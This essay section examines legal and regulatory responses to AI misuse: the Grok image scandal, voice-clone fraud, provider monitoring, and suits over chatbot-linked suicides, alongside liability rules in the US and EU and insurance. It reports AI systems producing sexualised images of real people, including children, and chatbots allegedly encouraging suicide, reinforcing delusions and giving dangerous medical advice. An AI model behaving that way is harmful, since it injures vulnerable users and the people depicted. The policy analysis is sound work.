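### Grok's image tool

The largest known episode took place mostly in the open on X, Elon Musk's social network. In late 2025, users found that the site's built-in chatbot, Grok, would undress people in photographs, including children. *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, describes a "deluge" of such images.

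The research group AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week after Christmas. Computer Weekly reported that 53% of the images in the study showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. These figures indicate how people were using the tool, but they aren't a count of crimes, because some of the images may have been legal or requested by the people in them.

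Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January 2026. RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* reports that X, meanwhile, announced it would block users from generating such images in countries where they are illegal, and limited image tools in the Grok account to paying subscribers. Subscribers have usually given payment details, which can help identify them, roughly as a number plate helps identify a driver. But charging for the tool doesn't make its images less harmful, and anyone outside the blocked countries could still target people inside them.

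The formal process is much slower. Ofcom must gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and consider the company's response before making a final one. In October, nine months after the investigation began, it was still publishing updates (Ofcom, 2026). X changed its product long before any penalty, so the threat of one, or the bad publicity, may have been enough. A company with a well-known name, British users and advertisers has a lot to lose.

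Fines are less likely to deter the operators of small foreign sites. In a letter to a House of Lords committee, Griffiths (2026), who leads Ofcom's online safety work, explained that it is hard to collect fines from overseas sites with no British assets. Ofcom can ask a court to cut off a site's income or block it, but only while the site is breaking the rules. So an operator can block British users, refuse to pay the fine and reopen the site to them later. Griffiths suggested letting Ofcom seek such an order over an unpaid fine alone, and letting one order also cover copies of the same site.

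### Impersonation fraud

Fraud was a serious crime long before AI, so the law needed less updating. In November 2026 a Florida man was sentenced to 47 months in prison for impersonating a popular online streamer, partly with an AI imitation of the streamer's voice, and defrauding investors of about $260,000 in cryptocurrency (US Department of Justice, *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison*, 2026). His sentence was almost twice the maximum for publishing a deepfake of an adult.

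One 47-month prison sentence can't show how many similar schemes go unpunished, but it does show why the penalty isn't the main problem. If the chance of conviction for such a scheme were 1%, the expected punishment would be 0.47 months, or about two weeks in prison. At a 50% chance, it would be nearly two years. A fraudster who thought this way might accept an expected two weeks in prison for $260,000, but would not accept nearly two years.

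A drunk driver gains much less than a fraudster, perhaps the price of a taxi, and can get home legally by other means. The fraudster has no comparable alternative, because the purpose of fraud is to take the victim's money.

Many fraudsters also work from other countries. The US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Announces Results of Law Enforcement and Private Industry Joint Disruption Week* (2026) describes a "disruption week" that American authorities and private companies held in October 2026 against scam accounts and criminal networks in West Africa. Closing accounts makes fraud more expensive even when police can't reach the people behind it. Unlike deterrence, this works even on fraudsters who aren't afraid of arrest, but they can open new accounts, and AI can help them do so quickly.

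The FTC is also looking at companies that fraudsters depend on. CyberScoop's *The FTC’s AI portfolio is about to get bigger* reported that the agency was looking for ways to block scams that use cloned voices. In September, the FTC asked for public comments on whether to update its impersonation rule to cover advertising systems that may help spread such scams, according to Newsroom America. Holding platforms responsible resembles holding a bar liable for serving a drunk customer. The platform is easier to find than the fraudster, and it receives the advertisement before the victim sees it.

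### What takes the place of a breath test?

The closest counterpart to roadside testing is an AI provider checking what users ask for and what its model produces. The provider can refuse a request, warn the user, close the account or report the user to the police. Unlike a police force, it could in principle check every request, and a user who knew this would have reason to expect a much higher chance of detection than any driver in New South Wales.

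Reports already lead to arrests for child sexual abuse material. American providers don't have to look for such material, but they must report any they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes the reports to police. Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn, in the technology blog Techdirt, describe several arrests of people who used Grok to make such images, some of them after reports from X. In another case, an Ohio man received 14 years for distributing real abuse images and for using AI to alter pictures of real children. That investigation began with tips about what he distributed on a messaging service, according to the US Department of Justice's *Hilliard man sentenced to 14 years in prison*.

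Published counts of such reports are hard to interpret. OpenAI made 75,027 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2025, compared with 947 a year earlier. The increase could reflect more users, new features for uploading images, better detection or more abuse. The count doesn't show how many people OpenAI reported, how many of them the police arrested, or how much abuse the company missed. It also excludes fraud and sexual deepfakes of adults, which American companies have no similar duty to report. A provider that bans a fraudster may not tell anyone, and the fraudster can move to a competitor.

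A ban from one AI provider is much weaker than losing a driving licence, which applies to every car. Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone and used more than 100 web-based models, according to the US Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty*. If one provider had banned him, he could have switched to another. A driver can similarly avoid an alcohol interlock by using another car, but few drivers have access to so many alternatives.

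A person can also run a downloaded model on a private computer, with no account to close and no provider to file a report. In Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026), experts warn that prosecuting abusive uses of AI is becoming harder. According to CyberScoop, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told Congress that much sexual deepfake material comes from abroad. He said the people behind it already take criminal risks and would not be very responsive to a civil agency.

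However, people who use AI to hurt someone usually have to contact others to do it. A fraudster must reach a victim and collect the money, and a person who wants to humiliate an ex-partner with an AI-generated image must send it to somebody. Phone companies, banks and websites therefore have a chance to detect the crime even if no AI company does. This stage of misuse most resembles driving on a public road. People who keep the images to themselves never reach this stage, and they do less harm but still violate the person pictured.

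Another approach is to restrict the tools. San Francisco's city attorney told Apple and Google in July 2026 to remove 13 "nudify" apps from their stores, and Minnesota has passed a law against the technology itself. Grok's maker, xAI, sued to block the law, arguing that it violates free speech. Masnick dislikes both the apps and the company but thinks xAI has a good case because the law is so broad. Even a legally sound version would not affect copies of the tools already on private computers, but it could still stop many casual users, who might not know how to run a model themselves.

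### The cost of watching everyone

A breath test takes a minute or two and measures only alcohol. An AI provider that checks every conversation for misuse may also learn about the illnesses, debts and marriages of its users, most of whom will never misuse AI.

As with alcohol detectors in cars, false alarms are a bigger problem when offenders are rare. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users and one in 10,000 tries to commit fraud or make an illegal image in a given week. A detector that is right 99.9% of the time would catch 99,900 of the 100,000 offenders and wrongly flag almost a million other people. About 91% of those flagged would be innocent. They might include a novelist writing about a swindler or a bank employee preparing a warning for customers.

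A false positive is a nuisance if the chatbot only refuses one request. But if the provider reports every flagged user to the police, a million innocent people a week come under suspicion, and officers have no time for the real cases. Providers could reduce the harm by letting automatic checks refuse requests and requiring a trained person to review each case before any report to the police. But that person would be reading private conversations, most of them innocent.

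Close monitoring suits image tools better than general conversation. A request to undress a person in a photograph is fairly strong evidence of misuse by itself, and a company can check for it without reading the user's private conversations. Fraud is harder to detect from prompts, because a request to write a message often looks innocent until someone knows who will receive it. Monitoring payments and suspicious accounts may therefore catch more fraudsters than monitoring prompts, with less intrusion on everyone else.

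### Who might be deterred?

Beck doubts that the Take It Down Act can prevent isolated cases, in which a classmate or former boyfriend makes a few images of someone he knows. Police pay less attention to these offenders than to a man with millions of views. But these offenders are the most like ordinary drink-drivers. The victim can often guess who they are, they live in the same jurisdiction as the victim, and they have a school place or a job to lose. If police and schools acted on most complaints, and people knew it, the threat of punishment might be an effective deterrent.

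Many Grok users seem to belong to this group, since they made their requests in public, from their own accounts, apparently without much fear or shame. Masnick and colleagues report that Musk had joined in by asking Grok for a picture of himself in a bikini and replying "perfect" to the result. He later warned that people who used Grok to make illegal images would "suffer consequences". Drink-driving became less acceptable only after years of campaigning.

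Researchers don't need a national count of deepfakes to test whether punishment deters people from making or sharing them. They could survey teenagers anonymously before and after their school starts acting on every complaint, much as British surveys questioned drivers around the 1967 Act. The survey could ask whether they had made or shared deepfakes and how likely they thought they were to be caught.

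## Who pays when an AI system injures someone?

Victims usually get compensation only if someone sues, because imprisoning a deepfaker or a fraudster does not pay for a victim's treatment, and neither does improving a safeguard. American families and state governments have brought more than two dozen such suits over AI. Only one of the leading cases below has reached a verdict, and it concerned a car's driver-assistance system.

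| Case | What the plaintiffs allege | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | A chatbot contributed to a 14-year-old's suicide | Settlement, January 2026 |
| Raine v. OpenAI | ChatGPT contributed to a 16-year-old's suicide | Before trial, alongside similar cases |
| Nine states' suits against OpenAI | The company misled people about ChatGPT's safety | Filed in June and October 2026 |
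| Women's suit against xAI | Grok made sexual deepfakes of them | Judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas |
| Benavides v. Tesla | Autopilot contributed to a fatal crash | Jury verdict, August 2025 |

### Garcia: is a chatbot a product?

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after becoming intensely attached to a Character.AI chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies and Google that October. She complained about what the characters had told her son and about the app's design. The app did not, for example, check users' ages or let them exclude indecent content.

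In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim, so the ruling did not find either company at fault.

Character Technologies argued that its chatbot was a service, so product liability law did not apply. Courts don't usually treat words and ideas as products. For example, they had rejected product liability claims over a video game that allegedly inspired a stabbing. But a Florida court had let a person hit by a Lyft driver sue over the design of Lyft's app, which had allegedly distracted the driver. Judge Conway made the same distinction, treating Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it.

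Goldman (2025), a law professor, calls this distinction illusory in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, arguing that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. This is a good objection to the claim that a chatbot failed to discourage suicide, which is largely about the chatbot's words. It is weaker against the claim about a missing age check, because a company can add one without changing a word its characters write. Goldman also argued that an app can't be defective for lacking an age check, because the First Amendment bars the government from requiring one online. A month later the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornography sites, so that argument is now too broad.

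Conway also let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component. The MacPherson case had left open whether a component maker, in that case Buick's wheel supplier, could be liable. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to Character.AI's design and helped to integrate it. Conway wrote that it would not have been enough if Character Technologies had merely used similar technology that Google had made public. The ruling was therefore narrower than Goldman's fear that any developer whose model another firm builds into a product could become strictly liable for the result.

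None of these questions reached a jury. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). They also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026) reported that the court documents did not disclose the terms. A settlement pays the family but does not establish that the company was liable, and other courts don't have to follow Conway's ruling.

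### Is a chatbot's output protected speech?

Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment barred the whole case because users have a right to receive the chatbot's output. Conway let the company rely on its users' rights but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. She cited a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when a website uses an AI model to determine what content to remove.

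The free-speech group FIRE filed a brief arguing that this broke with a long tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media. FIRE's case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls the judge's analysis cursory. Goldman finds it absurd to doubt that words strung together are speech. FIRE and Goldman have the stronger argument on this narrow point. If a chatbot's output were not speech, the government could presumably forbid chatbots to criticise the president.

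But classifying the output as speech would not decide the case, because people can be liable for some of what they say, including fraud and defamation. A harder problem for the families is that courts have repeatedly dismissed suits that blamed songs, films or games for violence or suicide. If publishers had to pay whenever a troubled person reacted badly, they would avoid dark subjects.

A film is the same for everyone who watches it, while a chatbot responds to one person, who may have just described a suicide plan. A court could rely on that difference to require more care from a chatbot company without imposing the same duty on film-makers. The parties settled *Garcia* before an appeal court could consider that argument.

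### Raine and the misuse defence

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. They allege that OpenAI had technology to block users who asked for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

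OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reported OpenAI's claims that the chatbot directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he told it his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. Even if both claims are true, they don't settle whether ChatGPT caused his death, because a chatbot could refer someone to help 100 times and still make things worse in its other messages.

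OpenAI's second defence is that if ChatGPT did contribute, the cause was Raine's own "misuse" or "unforeseeable use" of it. Futurism reported that the company also accused him of breaking its terms of service by using ChatGPT while under age.

No court has ruled on these arguments in Raine's case. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported that in February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned. Coordination spares the courts from repeating the same preparatory work in each suit and does not decide the claims.

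The families' motion discussed eight of the 12 cases, and only five of those involved a death, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), so MLex is wrong to describe all 12 as wrongful death suits. The five people who died were aged 16 to 48, so safeguards for teenagers would have covered only some of them. Across the 12 cases, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

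### The states' suits

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. Rinkerman (2026) describes it as the first such suit by a state and notes that Florida's attorney general had also opened a criminal investigation. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits that share lawyers and long passages of text.

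Bernard and Hendrix (2026) summarise the eight complaints in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The main allegation is that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly to parents, when it was not. The examples include ChatGPT encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping with suicide or violence. The states also object to OpenAI's collection of children's data, and Iowa has a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. These are all allegations, and Bernard and Hendrix expect nine state courts to consider many of them in parallel.

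A state that sues over misleading safety claims can often win by showing that the claims were likely to deceive people, without having to prove, as a family would, that ChatGPT caused a particular death. But any penalty may go to the state, so a win might not compensate anyone who was hurt.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, who was standing beside the vehicle, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

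Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, whose foot on the accelerator had overridden Autopilot's speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and oversold what it could do. In August 2025 a federal jury found that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately. It assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla.

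The jury valued the harm at $129 million, and Tesla's 33% share came to about $43 million. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla has said it will appeal.

McGee was extremely careless, which reduced the compensation Tesla owed but did not remove its liability. This weakens the defence of a chatbot company that blames a user's misuse. The comparison is limited because nobody disputed that Autopilot was part of a product, and the case did not involve the First Amendment.

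### Does foreseeable misuse reach AI developers?

The *Larsen* ruling made carmakers design for crashes they could foresee but had not caused. The same reasoning applies fairly well to suicidal chatbot users. OpenAI has estimated that more than a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning in ChatGPT conversations, so it can hardly call such use unforeseeable now. But it published that estimate six months after Adam Raine died, and his parents will have to show what the company knew, or should have known, before his death.

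Terms of service are a weak defence if a company expects many users to break them. Courts didn't excuse carmakers when owners overloaded their cars in a way the maker could have predicted. But in *Dreisonstok*, the court held that a carmaker had to avoid unreasonable risks, not every foreseeable injury. OpenAI can use that case to argue that repeated referrals to a crisis line were reasonable care.

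Courts may be less willing to hold a developer responsible when a user deliberately hurts someone else. A woman has sued OpenAI in federal court over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

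A court might draw on the law on bars to decide whether a developer is liable when a chatbot's user attacks someone. A developer whose chatbot went on helping after the user described the planned attack would be like a bar that kept serving an obviously drunk customer. If the user asked only ordinary questions, the developer would be more like a garage that unknowingly sold petrol to an arsonist.

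The women suing xAI over Grok have a stronger argument on this point, because a request to undress someone in a photograph is enough to show misuse. They may never have used Grok, in which case they had no chance to protect themselves or accept any terms. A judge has refused to pause their proposed class action or transfer it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*, but the ruling decided only where and when the case will continue.

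Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that designers should answer for foreseeable misuse, such as a user asking a chatbot for false accusations against a real person. Because an AI model has no intentions and so can't be malicious, they would ask whether the people who designed, trained and deployed it took reasonable steps to reduce the risk. In their view, a firm should not be able to lower its duty of care by replacing an employee with a machine. The user who publishes the accusation can be liable too.

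### One death under three rules

A hypothetical case shows how much depends on the legal rule. Suppose 200,000 people in a suicidal crisis use a companion chatbot in a year. The chatbot recognises danger at the start of a conversation but often misses it later. A second check would correct this for $2 million a year and reduce suicides among these users that year from 24 to 20. The company knew this but left the check out, and the family of one of the 24 people who died sues.

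Under negligence, the court weighs the burden of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. At $13 million per life, roughly the US Department of Transportation's value, preventing four deaths is worth $52 million. Suppose the check also interrupts 10 million harmless conversations, each causing $1 of annoyance, bringing the total burden to $12 million. That is less than $52 million, so the company was careless to omit the check.

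To prove a design defect, the family would argue that including the second check would have been a safer design, and the court would make much the same calculation. The company's knowledge would matter less, because the court would be judging the product. But the family would first have to persuade the court that a chatbot is a product and that the missing check is a defect in the app rather than in the words it produces.

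American law applies a broader form of strict liability to activities such as blasting with dynamite. Under that rule, the family would only have to show that the chatbot caused the death, not that it was defective or that anyone was careless.

Proving that the missing check caused a particular death is the hardest part under all three rules. Twenty of the 24 people would have died anyway, so the chance that the missing check caused any one death is four in 24, or 17%. In a civil case, the plaintiff normally has to show that it more likely than not caused the death. On these figures alone, all 24 families would lose, although the company's choice killed four people. Statistics would be enough only if leaving out the check more than doubled the number of deaths, from 20 to over 40.

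The family can improve its chances with evidence about the individual. If the conversation shows that the chatbot talked the user out of telling a parent that night, the probability may be far above 17%. A seat belt leaves no such record of how it affected a person's thinking. But a jury would still have to judge what the user would have done otherwise, and no expert can calculate that the way an engineer can estimate how much a steering column added to an injury. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) also predicts that causation will decide many of the negligence and wrongful death claims.

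Causation should be easier to prove when a chatbot gives wrong practical advice. In one new case, parents allege that their daughter, who had epilepsy, died after ChatGPT drew up a schedule for her to reduce her anti-seizure medicine (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). If she followed the schedule, doctors can assess whether the lower dose led to her death.

Courts could also order the company to pay each of the 24 families a sixth of their loss. It would then pay for four deaths in total, the number it caused. Some American states do something similar for patients whose doctors reduced their chance of survival. But four families would get only a sixth of what they are owed, and the other 20 would get money for a death the company did not cause.

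### Negligence or strict liability?

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence as the main rule for AI developers, partly because it gives more weight to the benefits a risky activity brings to other people. Suppose an AI model is worth $100 million a year to its users, earns its developer $20 million, and causes $30 million of harm through misuse that no reasonable safeguard would stop. Society gains from the model, but a developer that had to pay for all of that harm would lose $10 million a year and withdraw it. Under negligence, the developer would pay only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented.

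John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, takes the opposite view and argues that makers should pay for harm caused by misuse. This would help victims of deepfakes and fraud, who often can't find the person responsible, let alone collect money from them. It would also give developers a reason to look for safeguards that no court or regulator has thought of. Under a negligence rule, the $30 million of harm in the example falls on the victims.

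Wentworth's rule would work best for narrow tools with an obvious misuse, such as an image generator that undresses people in photos. It is harder to defend for a general model, since we don't make carmakers pay when bank robbers escape by car. The rule would also probably stop many developers from releasing downloadable models, because they can't monitor or withdraw the copies.

A practical weakness of negligence is that an outsider may not be able to identify what the developer did wrong. Ramakrishnan would let a case go to the jury without further evidence of carelessness if the model's behavior closely resembled a crime or a deliberate wrong by a person. A chatbot that urged a user to die would probably qualify. This rule would help the family in the example show that the company was at fault, but not that the fault caused the death.

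Ramakrishnan also warns that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. OpenAI's estimate of suicidal planning, for example, helps both the public and people who sue the company. For this reason Ramakrishnan thinks lawsuits can't replace regulation before release. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) is more sceptical of the courts, and argues that judges without technical expertise could shape the technology in unintended ways. But it does not explain who should pay people injured before Congress acts.

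### American bills, and the risk of pre-emption

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle one of these disputes by defining AI systems as products. Injured people and attorneys general could sue a developer in federal court over an unreasonable design or a missing warning. A deployer could be liable if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. Companies could not use their terms of service to escape liability, and states could still give people stronger protection. The bill would not make causation any easier to prove, and companies could still raise First Amendment defenses.

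Some states have gone further or tried to. AI Frontiers describes a Rhode Island bill that would have made developers pay when an AI system injured someone who wasn't a user, if the same conduct by a human would have been negligent or intentional. Developers would have been liable however careful they had been. California has barred companies from defending themselves by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously, although they can still dispute that it caused the harm.

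Other federal proposals would limit what the states can do. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override burdensome state AI laws. It also wanted to stop states from penalising developers for crimes that other people commit with their models, which is nearly the reverse of Wentworth's rule.

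The families' suits rely mostly on general negligence and product liability rules that are much older than AI, so a federal law that overrode only AI-specific rules might not affect them. That would depend heavily on the law's details, as it did in *Geier*, where the savings clause did not protect the lawsuit.

### The European directive

European Union countries must apply a new Product Liability Directive from 9 December 2026. It covers products that go on the market after that date and expressly includes software and AI systems, whether the customer downloads them or uses them online. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

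The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the harm if such defects typically cause that kind of harm. The family in the example could argue that suicide is the kind of harm a missing crisis check typically causes. The company could try to rebut this by showing that 20 of the 24 people would have died anyway.

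The American argument about words still partly applies under the directive, whose preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, from the definition of a product. Under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that wrong advice in a health column did not make a newspaper a defective product. The column had told a reader to leave grated horseradish on her skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot company could compare its chatbot's bad advice to that column, but the comparison is imperfect because software produces the chatbot's advice and software is now a product.

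The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, as well as some damage to property and data. It does not cover purely financial loss or invasion of privacy. Many victims of AI fraud will therefore have to use other laws, as will many victims of sexual deepfakes who cannot show medically recognised psychological harm.

### Will insurers pay?

An injured person who wins a lawsuit will collect little if the defendant has no money. Car insurance solves most of this problem on the road, but a small firm that offers a chatbot may have a policy that excludes AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Several large insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, had asked regulators in 2025 for permission to use AI exclusions, though AIG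 said it had no plans to apply them yet. Many policies don't mention AI, and these may still cover an injury it causes.

Insurers can price car crashes because they have decades of claims and because most crashes are independent of one another. Suppose 10,000 drivers each have a 1% chance of causing $50,000 of damage in a year. The insurer can expect about 100 claims, costing $5 million in total, and it will seldom get many more or fewer. Now suppose 10,000 firms use the same AI model, and each year there is a 1% chance that a bad update makes it cause $50,000 of damage at every one of them. The average cost is again $5 million a year, but in a year with a bad update the insurer owes $500 million.

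Munich Re has sold insurance for AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. These policies mainly protect businesses that lose money or face claims when an AI system performs badly. Insurers that sell them have a reason to test the system first, as car insurers did when they began crash-testing cars. Nearly every US state requires drivers to have insurance, but no US law requires it of chatbot companies.
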